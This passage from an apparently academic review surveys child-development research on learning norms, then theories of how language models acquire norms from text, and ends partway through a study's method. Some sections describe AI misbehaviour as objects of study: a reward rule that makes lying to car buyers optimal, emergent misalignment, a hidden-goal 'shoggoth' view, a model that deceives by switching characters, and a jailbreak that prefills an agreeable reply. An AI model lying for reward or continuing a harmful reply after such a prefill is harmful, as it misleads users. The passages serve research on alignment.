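What people are told can change how much they give if it is specific enough. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study by House and colleagues in which children aged four to fifteen in six societies watched a video of a local adult calling one of two ways of dividing something "right" and the other "wrong." In every society, children chose the generous option more often after an adult had endorsed it than after an adult had said that both were OK. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger with age. Unlike the children in Bryan and Walbek's study, these children did not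 see a stingy example that contradicted what they were told.

In a study by McAuliffe and colleagues, which Schroeder and colleagues also describe, an experimenter told American children aged four to nine either how many candies they should give away or how many most children give. Children gave more after hearing a generous number than a selfish one, and the kind of statement made no difference. Children at this age can evidently act on a norm that someone has only reported. But in these experiments the speaker was addressing the child, usually about the choice the child was about to make.

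### Overheard talk

People also learn from conversations that aren't meant for them, which is the closest human counterpart to learning from forum threads. *The Influence of Direct and Overheard Messages on Children's Attitudes Toward Novel Social Groups* (Lane, Conder and Rottman, 2019) describes two experiments with 153 children aged four to nine. The children heard brief negative messages about unfamiliar groups of people, either addressed to them or overheard. They had no earlier opinion of these groups, so any dislike had to come from the experiment. According to Vanderbilt University (2019), where Lane and Conder worked, overhearing a few seconds of such talk was enough to affect children as young as preschool age.

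In the thesis *Overhearing Children's and Adults' Negative Messages Influences Children's Intergroup Attitudes*, Conder tested whether the attitude lasts. 131 children aged three to nine overheard an adult or a child who made either negative claims or no claims about an unfamiliar group. Conder measured the children's attitudes directly and indirectly, immediately afterward and again two weeks later. Both times, children who had overheard the negative claims were more negative toward the group.

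Conder and Lane (2020) studied the same question in *Overhearing Brief Negative Messages has Lasting Effects on Children's Attitudes Toward Novel Social Groups*, using a speaker on a video call. They expected an adult caller to have more influence than a child, presumably because adults know more, but the caller's age made no difference, according to a summary by the Society for Research in Child Development (2021). In Kelman's theory, people make an opinion their own because they find its source credible, but if the children found the adult more credible, their attitudes didn't reflect it.

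Conder (2021), in *Overhearing messages about social groups and the development and measurement of children's intergroup attitudes*, observes that other people's claims seem to strengthen bias more in children of about seven to ten than in younger ones. One possible reason is that older children can infer more from a short remark, for instance that it reflects what people in general think.

These experiments show that a person can absorb an evaluation from talk addressed to someone else, without any reward and without acting on it. They are less informative about norms, because "Those people are bad" isn't a rule about what anyone should do, and a child who believes it might still treat a member of the group fairly. The children told the researchers how they felt about the group, but not whether they would have shared quarters with one of its members. The children in Neighborhood X showed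 that judgments and conduct can change independently.

The two-week delay is also a mild test of whether the effect lasts. It is mild because the children knew the group only from the experiment, so they were unlikely to hear about it in the meantime, and nobody told them that its members were kind. A harder test would expose children to later conversations that contradicted the first. Conder and Lane recommend research on positive messages to learn whether overheard praise influences children as much as overheard abuse.

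### Whom children copy

People learn more from some of the people they watch than from others. In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms* (Oláh and Király, 2019), 45 three-year-olds watched videos of two young women using household tools. One cut paper with scissors and ate with a fork, while the other cut up a banana with the scissors and combed her hair with the fork. Both acted confidently and got the result they wanted. Each woman then built a tower of blocks, one using a double-length block for the middle and the other using two short ones.

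The children then got the blocks. Twelve built something of their own. Of the 33 who clearly followed one of the women, 26 followed the one who used tools conventionally. The researchers had also varied whether the women waved and said "Hi" to the camera, a signal that they meant to teach. The greeting made no difference, as 13 children followed the conventional woman in each condition.

So three-year-olds copied a person in an unrelated matter because she respected ordinary conventions. They may have thought she belonged to their own group, as Oláh and Király suggest, or simply that someone who combs her hair with a fork is also unreliable about building towers. Either way, the experiment tests whom children copy, not whether they hold the conventions themselves, and the children had no incentive to choose the other tower.

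Moral conduct is a weaker cue than this might suggest. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) studied the human habit of copying steps that plainly serve no purpose. Their 89 participants were about five years old. In the two experimental groups, each child drew with three adults until one of them tore up another's picture. The third adult comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Then either the wrongdoer or the helper showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, adding four useless steps such as clapping and pushing a lever. The adults said to do it however the child liked, and left the room.

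On their own, children copied an average of 2.1 useless steps from the helper and 1.6 from the wrongdoer, a difference that could be due to chance. Children in a third group, who had seen no demonstration, performed 0.6 of the steps. Next, the other adult got a marble out without the useless steps, and the child had another turn. Copying fell to 1.2 steps in the helper group and 1.0 in the wrongdoer group.

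In Schleihauf and Hoehl's interpretation, children at first copy more or less automatically, and once they know of a better method, they think about whom they would like to resemble. They point out that after the better method appeared, copying of the helper stayed reliably above the third group's level, while copying of the wrongdoer didn't. But two comparisons may hardly differ even if one passes a statistical threshold and the other narrowly fails it. The researchers acknowledge that when they compared the two groups directly, they found no reliable difference in how far copying had dropped. The safer conclusion is that five-year-olds will copy someone they have just seen behave cruelly, at least in a matter unconnected with the cruelty, even with no one there to please.

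Group membership may influence whom children copy more than good behavior does. Schleihauf and Hoehl describe an experiment in which Wilks and colleagues put children aged four to eight into arbitrary groups. The children kept copying their own group's way of doing a task even after members of the group had behaved badly. Learners who copy this readily need some protection against bad examples, but in these experiments a person's bad character did little to discourage copying.

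### Acting first

Other experiments had the learner act as well as watch, and they give weaker support to the idea that watching is enough. Rosenhan and White (1966), in *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior*, had fourth- and fifth-graders play a bowling game alongside an adult who won gift certificates and gave half of them to charity. The children later played alone. Children in a comparison group, who had not seen the adult, gave nothing. Among those who had, the children who gave in private were mainly those who had already given in the adult's presence.

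Rosenhan and White took this to mean that children needed to rehearse generosity as well as see it. Another explanation is that generous children give whether or not an adult is present. Because the children had chosen whether to give the first time, the experiment can't separate the effects of practice and character.

In *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, White (1967) required some children to practice giving, had others only watch, and let a third group watch and then practice if they wished. White recorded what all of them gave in private, both immediately and several days later. The children who only watched did not give reliably more than a comparison group. White concluded that observation alone isn't enough when children have something worth keeping, and that researchers had overstated the importance of imitation.

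This conflicts with Rushton's finding that a generous example still had an effect after two months. The size of the temptation could explain the difference, since a norm that children follow when the temptation is small may give way when it is larger. If so, the children in White's study may have understood that the adult's conduct was admirable and kept their certificates anyway.

Acting may change people partly by changing how they see themselves. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) got children to give away some of their winnings. They then told some children that giving had been a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they must be the kind of people who like to help. Among children of about eight, the remark about their character did more to make them generous later in other situations. Five-year-olds showed no such benefit, and with ten-year-olds praise for the act worked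 about as well.

All of these children had given something and heard a kind word about it, so the difference lay in how the adult had explained their action to them. This is good evidence on the test of reach. It also suggests that what people learn from acting depends on how they describe what they did, and that a child needs some idea of having a lasting character before a description of it can have much effect. But an eight-year-old could also hear "you're a helpful person" as an expectation to live up to, in which case the norm still depends on someone else's opinion.

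Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues studied toddlers' motives for obeying by watching mothers ask their children to put toys away or to leave attractive objects alone. Some children took up the task eagerly and kept at it without reminders, which Kochanska called committed compliance. Others did as they were told only while their mother kept prompting, which she called situational compliance. Both kinds of compliance could get the toys put away, but only committed compliance was associated with keeping the mother's rules when she was out of the room.

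That supports Kelman's view that obedience under pressure differs from internalization, and shows that an observer can sometimes tell them apart before the pressure goes away. It doesn't show that eager obedience produces internalization, because Kochanska didn't assign children to be eager. An easygoing temperament or a warm relationship with their mother might have caused both the eagerness and the later good behavior.

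Jensen and colleagues cite work in which giving young children material rewards for helping made them help less, while a parent's presence or encouragement had no effect. If the children already wanted to help, the rewards may have led them to see helping as a job rather than a kindness.

In the best-known experiment on how people's own actions affect their attitudes, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave male students an hour of deliberately tedious work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. Each group had twenty students. On a scale from −5 to +5, those paid $1 later rated the work 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who told no lie. Festinger attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs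 that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. By this explanation, $20 was enough to excuse the lie, whereas students paid $1 could reduce their discomfort by deciding that the work hadn't been so bad.

Many later experiments replaced the lie with an essay. Students wrote in favor of something they opposed, and the experimenter either stressed that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write. According to the theory, the students who felt free should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a test of this design with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, a sample large enough to detect quite a small effect. People who were told they could refuse ended up with much the same attitudes as people who were simply told to write.

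The replication did find that both groups were more favorable to the position they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral. So producing an argument may shift a person's opinion even if the person was told to produce it. But the result that dissonance theory needs did not replicate. The writers could have been persuaded by the reasons they thought up, or could have tried to look consistent on the questionnaire, and neither explanation requires discomfort about having acted freely.

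In the original experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith asked whether the students had come to believe the lie they told, but not whether telling it had changed their views on lying, which matters more for norms. The students might have become more tolerant of lying or resolved never to do it again, and their opinions about turning pegs can't show which. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people adopt the norm their actions express.

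### Short delays, small samples and learners with a past

Most of these experimenters tested people within the hour. The longer delays were a week for the forbidden toys, two weeks for the overheard remarks and two months for Rushton's generous example. In between, the children went about their ordinary lives and none of the experimenters tried to teach them the opposite, so the results don't show whether a norm would survive later training that opposed it. Schroeder and colleagues cite a mentoring program whose effects on children's helpfulness and cooperation were still visible after two years. But a mentor sets an example, gives advice, responds to what the child does and becomes someone the child cares about, so we can't tell which of these produced the effects.

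The samples add to the uncertainty. Eleven three-year-olds per condition are enough to detect a strong preference, but a study that small could easily miss a weak one. Schroeder and colleagues had more children, but 95 of the 99 had two parents of European ancestry, and most lived in homes their parents owned. Children who have grown up among less generous neighbors might respond differently to a slideshow of generous ones. The induced-compliance research gives particular reason to be cautious about older findings, because decades of smaller experiments had made the effect of choice look secure.

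Every participant arrived with motives and relationships, a problem that larger samples wouldn't solve. Jensen and colleagues report that 14-month-old infants already hand people objects they can't reach. The children in the bowling game wanted gift certificates, and Kochanska's toddlers had lived with their mothers all their lives. When such a child watches someone share and then shares, the example may have taught the child a norm, or it may have shown the child where to apply a concern they already had.

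One experiment comes close to showing that people can acquire a new motive by watching others. *Cultural Incentive Learning*, a review from 2025, describes children aged three to five who received a plastic disc whenever they got something right. At first the disc did not improve their performance. The children then saw other children receive the same disc, without seeing what they had done to earn it, and after that the disc did improve their performance. According to the review, they inferred that their peers wanted the disc and came to want it too. This explanation assumes that the children were already inclined to want what other children want. Without that inclination, they could have learned only that other children get discs.

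## Theories of what a model learns from other people's words

Unlike the children in those experiments, who already wanted things such as candy or a mother's approval, a language model starts out as a set of random numbers and has no wants. Theories of what it learns from other people's words therefore begin with what its training rewards, and they differ on how much that training can produce beyond good prediction.

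### What each objective rewards

In pretraining, the loss described earlier covers every token of a text:

L_pre = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning usually adds up only the terms at the set of positions A, where the Assistant is speaking:

L_ft = −Σₜ∈A log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning has no text to match. It raises the average score R of the replies y that the model writes to a prompt x:

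J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(x, y)

The sum runs over every reply the model could write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 sellers on a used-car forum lie about the mileage, and that nothing earlier in the thread shows which ones. Let q be the probability the model gives to the lie. Its average pretraining loss on this prediction is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.3. Continuations sampled from the ideal predictor would therefore contain the lie in 30% of such threads, the same rate as in the sellers' own posts.

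Fine-tuning changes the target to how often the writers of the example replies lied. If they never lied, the loss is lowest at q = 0, and if they lied in one reply out of twenty, it is lowest at q = 0.05. In both stages, the loss is lowest when the model matches the frequency in its training data.

In reinforcement learning, the probability of lying (q) that gives the highest expected score (J) depends on the scoring rule. If a sale scores 1, a lie always makes the sale, and telling the truth makes it 40 percent of the time, then J = q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest when the model always lies, even though most sellers on the forum told the truth. If the rule instead gives 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie, J is highest when the model never lies.

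Only reinforcement learning depends on the consequences of the model's own outputs. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed before training begins, so the targets are the same whatever the model would have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies that are scored, so changing the model changes which replies receive scores. The simplest algorithm computes the adjustment that would make a reply more likely and multiplies it by the reply's score. Supervised fine-tuning resembles a version of this algorithm in which someone else wrote every reply and every reply received the highest score.

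"Consequence" here means only the score the model receives, so a deceived buyer's anger affects the model only if the scoring rule accounts for it.

### Mistaking one's own guess for knowledge

A model that predicts people well can still go wrong when it acts in their place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

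The model does well as a spectator. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

Then the model plays. It picks box 1 by following its own probabilities, which amounts to tossing a coin. In the records, anyone who opened box 1 found the prize there, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty. The right answer is one half:

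P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The "do" marks an action that the player chose without knowing where the prize was, so the action is no evidence about where the prize was beforehand. The model has treated its own guess as the expert's, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. They conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

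Errors can compound when a model treats its own actions as evidence. In one simulation, a model imitated an expert on a gambling machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times out of 20. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and settled on the best one in all three runs.

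In ordinary text, the hidden factor is whatever the writer knew, felt or intended. An honest mechanic writes "the brakes are fine" after testing them, but the thread may never mention the test. A model that has learned from many such threads can write the same sentence to a buyer when no one has tested the brakes, and then continue as though someone had. The model would be copying what honest mechanics say without following the norm that makes them honest, which is to vouch only for what they have checked.

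Ortega and colleagues think some imitators can avoid this error. If the thread includes the inspection report, the model has the same grounds as the mechanic and doesn't make the error. They also describe a remedy in which the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done at that point. Without an expert available, they argue, training a reliable imitator from recordings alone is impossible in general, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer shows what would have followed.

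### Learning to act by reading about action

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found cases in which recordings are enough to learn strategies for discovering cause and effect. They asked whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments, then tested a version of this question on small artificial agents.

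The agents faced five variables, labelled A to E, that influenced one another in a pattern that changed with every episode. An expert program first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agents learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions. In every recording, D had no effect on E. The researchers then gave the agents new systems in which D was the main influence on E and let them run their own experiments. The agents discovered the connection and came close to the best possible results. Their choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

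This is consistent with the frog game because the expert there had private knowledge, whereas this expert began each episode as ignorant as the imitator and put everything it found out into the record. An agent that copied the procedure therefore learned the expert's reasons for acting as well as its actions. The agents also had to be able to intervene when their turn came, because they could not have found the new pattern by watching alone.

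Explanations let the agents learn from much less helpful recordings. In another experiment, the object that earned a reward always stood out in color, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. The researchers also trained the agents to predict a sentence explaining each outcome. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

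People in forum threads often explain why they disapprove of something. If a seller lies about a car's mileage, insults the buyer and delivers the car late, an angry reply could be about any of these, but "You lied to him about the odometer" makes clear that it is about the lie. On this evidence, a model should learn a more general rule from threads where people give reasons for their disapproval than from threads where they only express it.

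Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model without any fine-tuning. They put four worked examples of a similar puzzle in its prompt, with the answer always depending on two of three features. The model could then solve a puzzle that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. A purely passive learner can therefore do this with a good prompt, but the test doesn't show that it would experiment unprompted. The researchers expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

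None of these learners had to decide whether to adopt the expert's goal, because the agents received a cue indicating which variable to increase. A model could learn from forums how to keep buyers honestly informed, even in situations no one has written about, and use the same understanding to deceive them. The experiments therefore answer an objection about ability, but they don't show what a model does by default.

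### Many characters and one Assistant

The persona accounts address that default. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything people do without sharing anyone's aims, and a model can likewise simulate both a liar and his accuser without being either.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They pointed out that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not have settled on an object. If a user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In the same way, a model's words partway through a conversation may fit several speakers, and each further sentence narrows the range. Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a language model in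 more minimal terms, as a statistical model of the tokens in human text, and holds that this remains true after reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues turn these ideas into a theory of training called the persona selection model. According to this theory, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the responses users see.

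The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious elsewhere. They also use it to explain inoculation prompting, in which asking for the fault in the training prompt prevents the spread. They note that documents describing the Assistant can change its behavior too, as in the experiment with type hints, because descriptions are also evidence about a character.

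### How much one bad reply should count

The arithmetic of the theory shows why it matters who is speaking. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the Assistant's being careless, and a careless speaker is four times as likely as a careful one to produce a certain bad reply. If developers train the model to give that reply as the Assistant, the rule for updating probabilities gives

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.31

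If they are independent, five such replies multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 0.99. Five versions of one template, with only the make of car changed, might provide little more evidence than one reply.

If a stranger in a forum thread gives the same reply, the model should assign a higher probability to the stranger being careless. The probability that the Assistant is careless stays at 0.1, unless the reply changes the model's predictions about speakers in general.

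To see how large that indirect effect could be, suppose careless speakers give the bad reply 40 percent of the time and careful ones 10 percent. The model assigns equal probability to 5 percent and 15 percent of all speakers being careless, so it starts with a 0.1 probability that the Assistant is careless. One stranger's bad reply makes the higher share slightly more likely and raises that probability to about 0.106. Even bad replies from a million strangers couldn't raise it above 0.15, because the model assigns no probability to a higher share. The probability could rise further if the model allowed for a wider range of shares, but strangers' replies would still only be evidence of how common carelessness is, while five bad replies from the Assistant itself can show that it is more careless than most speakers.

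The gap narrows if the stranger resembles the Assistant. A careless reply from an AI system in a news story is evidence about a smaller group that includes the Assistant, so the model has a stronger basis for applying it to the Assistant.

Networks adjust their parameters a little at a time rather than carrying out this calculation explicitly, and the adjustments for one speaker can affect others. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply updating on evidence. The numbers are best read as predicting only that the Assistant's own words will count for much more than a stranger's.

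The same arithmetic applies to self-delusion. Suppose a model was never trained on a bad reply but happens to produce one in a conversation. If it treats its own words as evidence about who is speaking, the probability that it is voicing a careless character rises from 0.1 to 0.31, and the rest of the conversation gets worse. Under Ortega and colleagues' argument, the probability should stay at 0.1, because the model generated the slip itself, so the slip isn't evidence about who was speaking beforehand. Some attacks on chatbots rely on this weakness. Marks and colleagues describe how an attacker who can make a reply open with "Sure, I'm happy to help you" often gets the harmful remainder as well. After breaking a norm once, a model that infers its character from its last sentence may not go back to following it, though someone who holds the norm could.

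### Whether anything besides the persona has goals

Even if the Assistant character has learned to be honest, the whole system is honest only if nothing else is steering it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether something else is. At one end, the underlying model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask, which has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other end, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine that has no goals itself, and any goals belong to the characters it runs.

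A middle position is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the user would be deceived even though every character the model plays is honest.

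One reason to think that the persona accounts for most of the behavior is that adapting an existing character is easier than building a new agent. Pretraining has already produced ways of simulating people who pursue goals, and post-training reinforces conduct that a helpful person might show. But networks that began with random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so their pursuit of victory can't have come from a simulated person. The more reinforcement learning developers use, the more a language model could also develop goals that don't come from a persona.

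The direct evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6, given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, continued them as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This fits poorly with the idea of a hidden agent that pursues its own aims in every context. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip, it leaned towards the outcome the Assistant preferred across 50 variants, while the base model typically split about evenly between the two. In one variant, heads meant the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

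In that experiment the model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond its own turns. This could mean that the model itself has acquired the preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests, or that one character's traits have spread to the others, as the operating system view suggests. Marks and colleagues consider both explanations possible and are unsure how complete their theory is. Either way, the result shows that training on one speaker's replies can alter what the model writes for another, which is relevant to whether a norm has become the model's own.

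### Pattern completion in people

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that people play parts in much the same way as language models, whereas the persona accounts treat playing a part as something that sets models apart from people. In this theory, people act as if they answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The brain answers by completing a pattern, as a language model does.

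Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she also eats the banana, but this memory will affect what she does with apples on many other days. Alice doesn't calculate a reward in any of these cases.

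Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but they argue that a good enough pattern completer can reproduce whatever a reward-seeker would do. They consider their theory simpler because nobody has to specify the rewards in advance. The theory can also explain where tastes come from. For example, someone who remembers many happy evenings of folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again.

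In this theory, a norm exists where people in a community customarily approve of some behavior or disapprove of its opposite. A person may at first follow a new law only when the police are near. If she recalls the rule and acts on it often enough, it becomes consolidated, meaning that her brain's predictive network absorbs it and she follows it without recalling it. Leibo and colleagues say that she may then obey even when she is alone. Repetition alone would then have led her to meet one of the main tests for holding a norm.

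A language model could hold a norm as a rule in its prompt, which is like a rule a person has to keep in mind, or in its parameters, which is like a rule a person has absorbed. A researcher can tell the two apart by deleting the rule from the prompt and checking whether the model still behaves the same way.

But it matters what Alice has repeated, because Leibo and colleagues model consolidation as training the network on the person's own recollections and actions. They also allow that observation can contribute, since someone who sees everyone around her eating only vegetables may come to think "I am a vegetarian." But she is observing a community she belongs to. A base model has read the words of vegetarians, butchers and people who have never thought about it, and none of them is more "I" than the others. Such a model has no settled answer to the second of the three questions until a prompt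 or post-training supplies one.

Another difficulty with the third question is that Leibo and colleagues have the model predict what Alice "will" do in one version of the apple example and what she "should" do in another. They can move between the two because they think what is appropriate depends on what a community encourages. But that is a large step when the question is whether a model has learned a norm or a fact about behavior. For example, the children who saw the slideshow about an ungenerous neighborhood gave its residents less without changing their view of what was right.

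### The enactive objection

Enactivists in cognitive science reject the comparison between language models and people because they hold that minds arise from the activity of living bodies that have to keep themselves going. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this view to language. They reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that data could capture, and describe speaking as something people do together. Speaking requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that the speakers have something to lose. For example, a mechanic who vouches for bad brakes may lose customers or a friend. A language model has nothing at stake, so they attribute the values at work in a conversation with one to its users and developers.

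The objection is that language models lack a body that senses and moves, which more text would not give them. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that images and sound would not either, and only turn the model's library into a "media-library." Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) build on that analysis in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, granting that models produce text with the structure of purposeful speech but denying that they have purposes or norms of their own. A friend hearing about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or worried, and has to handle that tension while replying. Cuffari and colleagues argue that a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely because it has no such tension to handle.

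Cuffari and colleagues report another argument, that the loss function, which shapes everything the model does, lies wholly outside the model's operation. The same argument could apply to the score in reinforcement learning, since developers choose that too. If so, whether a language model learns by watching or by doing, a distinction that matters greatly to psychologists, does not affect whether it has norms.

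One reply is that people also get their norms from outside themselves. A girl who returns lost wallets got the standard from her aunt and her capacity for guilt from evolution, and she chose neither. An enactivist can answer that she had needs before she had the norm, so she gives something up by keeping it and may lose more by breaking it. A chatbot differs from a child in this respect. Whether something must have such needs and stakes to have a norm at all, or only to have one in the way people do, depends on what "having" a norm means.

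*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that next-token prediction and the lack of a body don't prove that a model merely shuffles symbols. It cites systematic generalization and multistep reasoning as evidence of functional understanding within limited domains, but also warns against inferring a mind from fluent prose. This position favors examining what a system reliably does, which is what the five tests for holding a norm measure. Those tests can't refute an enactivist, who could accept that a model passed all five and still say that it was very consistently carrying out someone else's norm.

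Some work in this tradition allows for artificial speakers. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) restates the three requirements as conditions that engineers can build into a system and check. Chat models without lasting memory meet none of them, and bodiless agents that negotiate in language meet only the participation requirement. Systems with a lasting body that bears the consequences of its conversations can meet all three. On this version of the view, a model would never acquire norms by reading more, but a different kind of machine might acquire them.

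### What the theories predict

The theories expect different results from training on third-person text.

| Theory | Effect of other people's words | What training on the Assistant's own replies adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | The model imitates conduct well, except where it rested on knowledge missing from the text | Feedback on the model's own outputs can correct the error |
| Passive learning of strategies | The model learns procedures that work in new cases, especially if the text gives reasons | More reliable use of those procedures |
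| Persona selection | More characters to draw on and slightly different expectations of speakers in general | A large change in the Assistant |
| Appropriateness | Repeated approval and disapproval become habits, if the model takes the norm to apply to someone like itself | Practice that consolidates the habits |
| Enactive critique | A record of people's norms | The developers' preferences, and still no norms of the model's own |

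Of these theories, persona selection makes the prediction most open to refutation. Training a model on sentences presented as the Assistant's words should change the Assistant's behavior much more than training it on the same sentences presented as a stranger's. If both changed it by a similar amount, that would suggest that training makes the conduct more likely whoever is speaking, and some results from fine-tuning on stories point that way. Persona selection could explain a modest effect from a stranger's words as a shift in what the model expects of people, but it could not explain an effect as large as that of the Assistant's own words.

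Reactions matter more in the appropriateness theory. By its definition of a norm, a model should learn something different from a thousand threads in which people lie and others rebuke them than from a thousand in which the lies pass without comment, even if the liars use the same words. Persona selection predicts less about this comparison, since none of the speakers is the Assistant. The work on passive learning suggests adding threads in which the rebukes include reasons, and testing the model on kinds of dishonesty that no thread mentions.

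The enactive critique makes no firm prediction about any of these experiments, because it concerns how to interpret a model's conduct. It does give a reason to expect a model to stop being honest when its instructions or its scoring rule favor dishonesty, since a system with nothing of its own at stake would then have no reason to keep the norm. If a model kept telling buyers the truth after its developers had begun to reward sales, enactivists would have to explain this by its earlier training, and a defender of the model's norms would look for the explanation there too.

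## The same sentences trained as the model's words or another person's

According to the persona accounts, a sentence should change the Assistant far more when the model learns it as the Assistant's words than when it learns it as a stranger's. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, came close to testing this. They trained chat models on the same few hundred sentences, presented either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and measured how much the models' answers changed on topics the sentences didn't mention. The sentences had 75 to 81 percent as much effect when presented as Sam's thoughts as when presented as the model's own replies.

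The sentences expressed beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable, rather than norms. Like a norm, a belief can affect what someone notices, says and does. The researchers therefore drew on a theory of depression for a way to tell whether a model had picked up more than a style of talking.

### Beck's layers of belief

Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, argued that people respond less to events than to their interpretations of them. The medical reference StatPearls (2026) describes three layers of interpretation. Automatic thoughts, a person's immediate reactions to an event, are on the surface. Intermediate beliefs, which include rules and assumptions, are beneath them, and core beliefs, which are sweeping ideas about oneself and the world, are the deepest layer.

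*Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man whose friend doesn't answer his greeting. He thinks, "she doesn't care about me." He may have a rule that if he lets his friends down they will stop caring about him, and a core belief that he is unlovable. Core beliefs can also affect actions. In *Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, Beck, Rush and colleagues (2024) describe a man who doesn't apply for jobs he wants because he believes he is incompetent. He then takes his unemployment as proof of his incompetence.

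If this theory also describes language models, training a model only on the automatic thoughts that come from one core belief should shift its answers at the other layers toward that belief in particular. A model that had merely learned to sound gloomy would become more likely to express every negative belief.

Wu and colleagues used three pairs of core beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They adapted 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, from clinical cases and paired them with ten questions about a person's immediate reaction, such as "What went through your mind?" For each pairing of a situation and a question, GPT-4o wrote one short reply reflecting each belief and one neutral reply. After missing a bus, someone who feels incapable might think, "I can't even read a timetable," while someone who feels unlovable might think, "They won't have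 waited for me."

This produced 343 replies per belief, except for "lovable," which had 342. An automatic screen rejected replies that named the belief, though words naming it remained in at most 1.2 percent of the replies kept. The researchers then trained ten open-weight chat models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. In the main version, the model learned to produce the replies in its own turn, with an instruction to be "an ordinary person talking with a counselor."

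### How a model takes a questionnaire

To measure the effect, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 situations, twelve at each of eight levels of Beck's model. The levels include automatic thoughts, core beliefs, rules, coping, what a person notices or remembers, and how a person explains events. Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinicians who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5 percent of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7 percent expected from guessing.

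The models didn't write anything. The researchers calculated how probable each of the six replies was as the model's response to a context c, and averaged over the reply's tokens:

score(r) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

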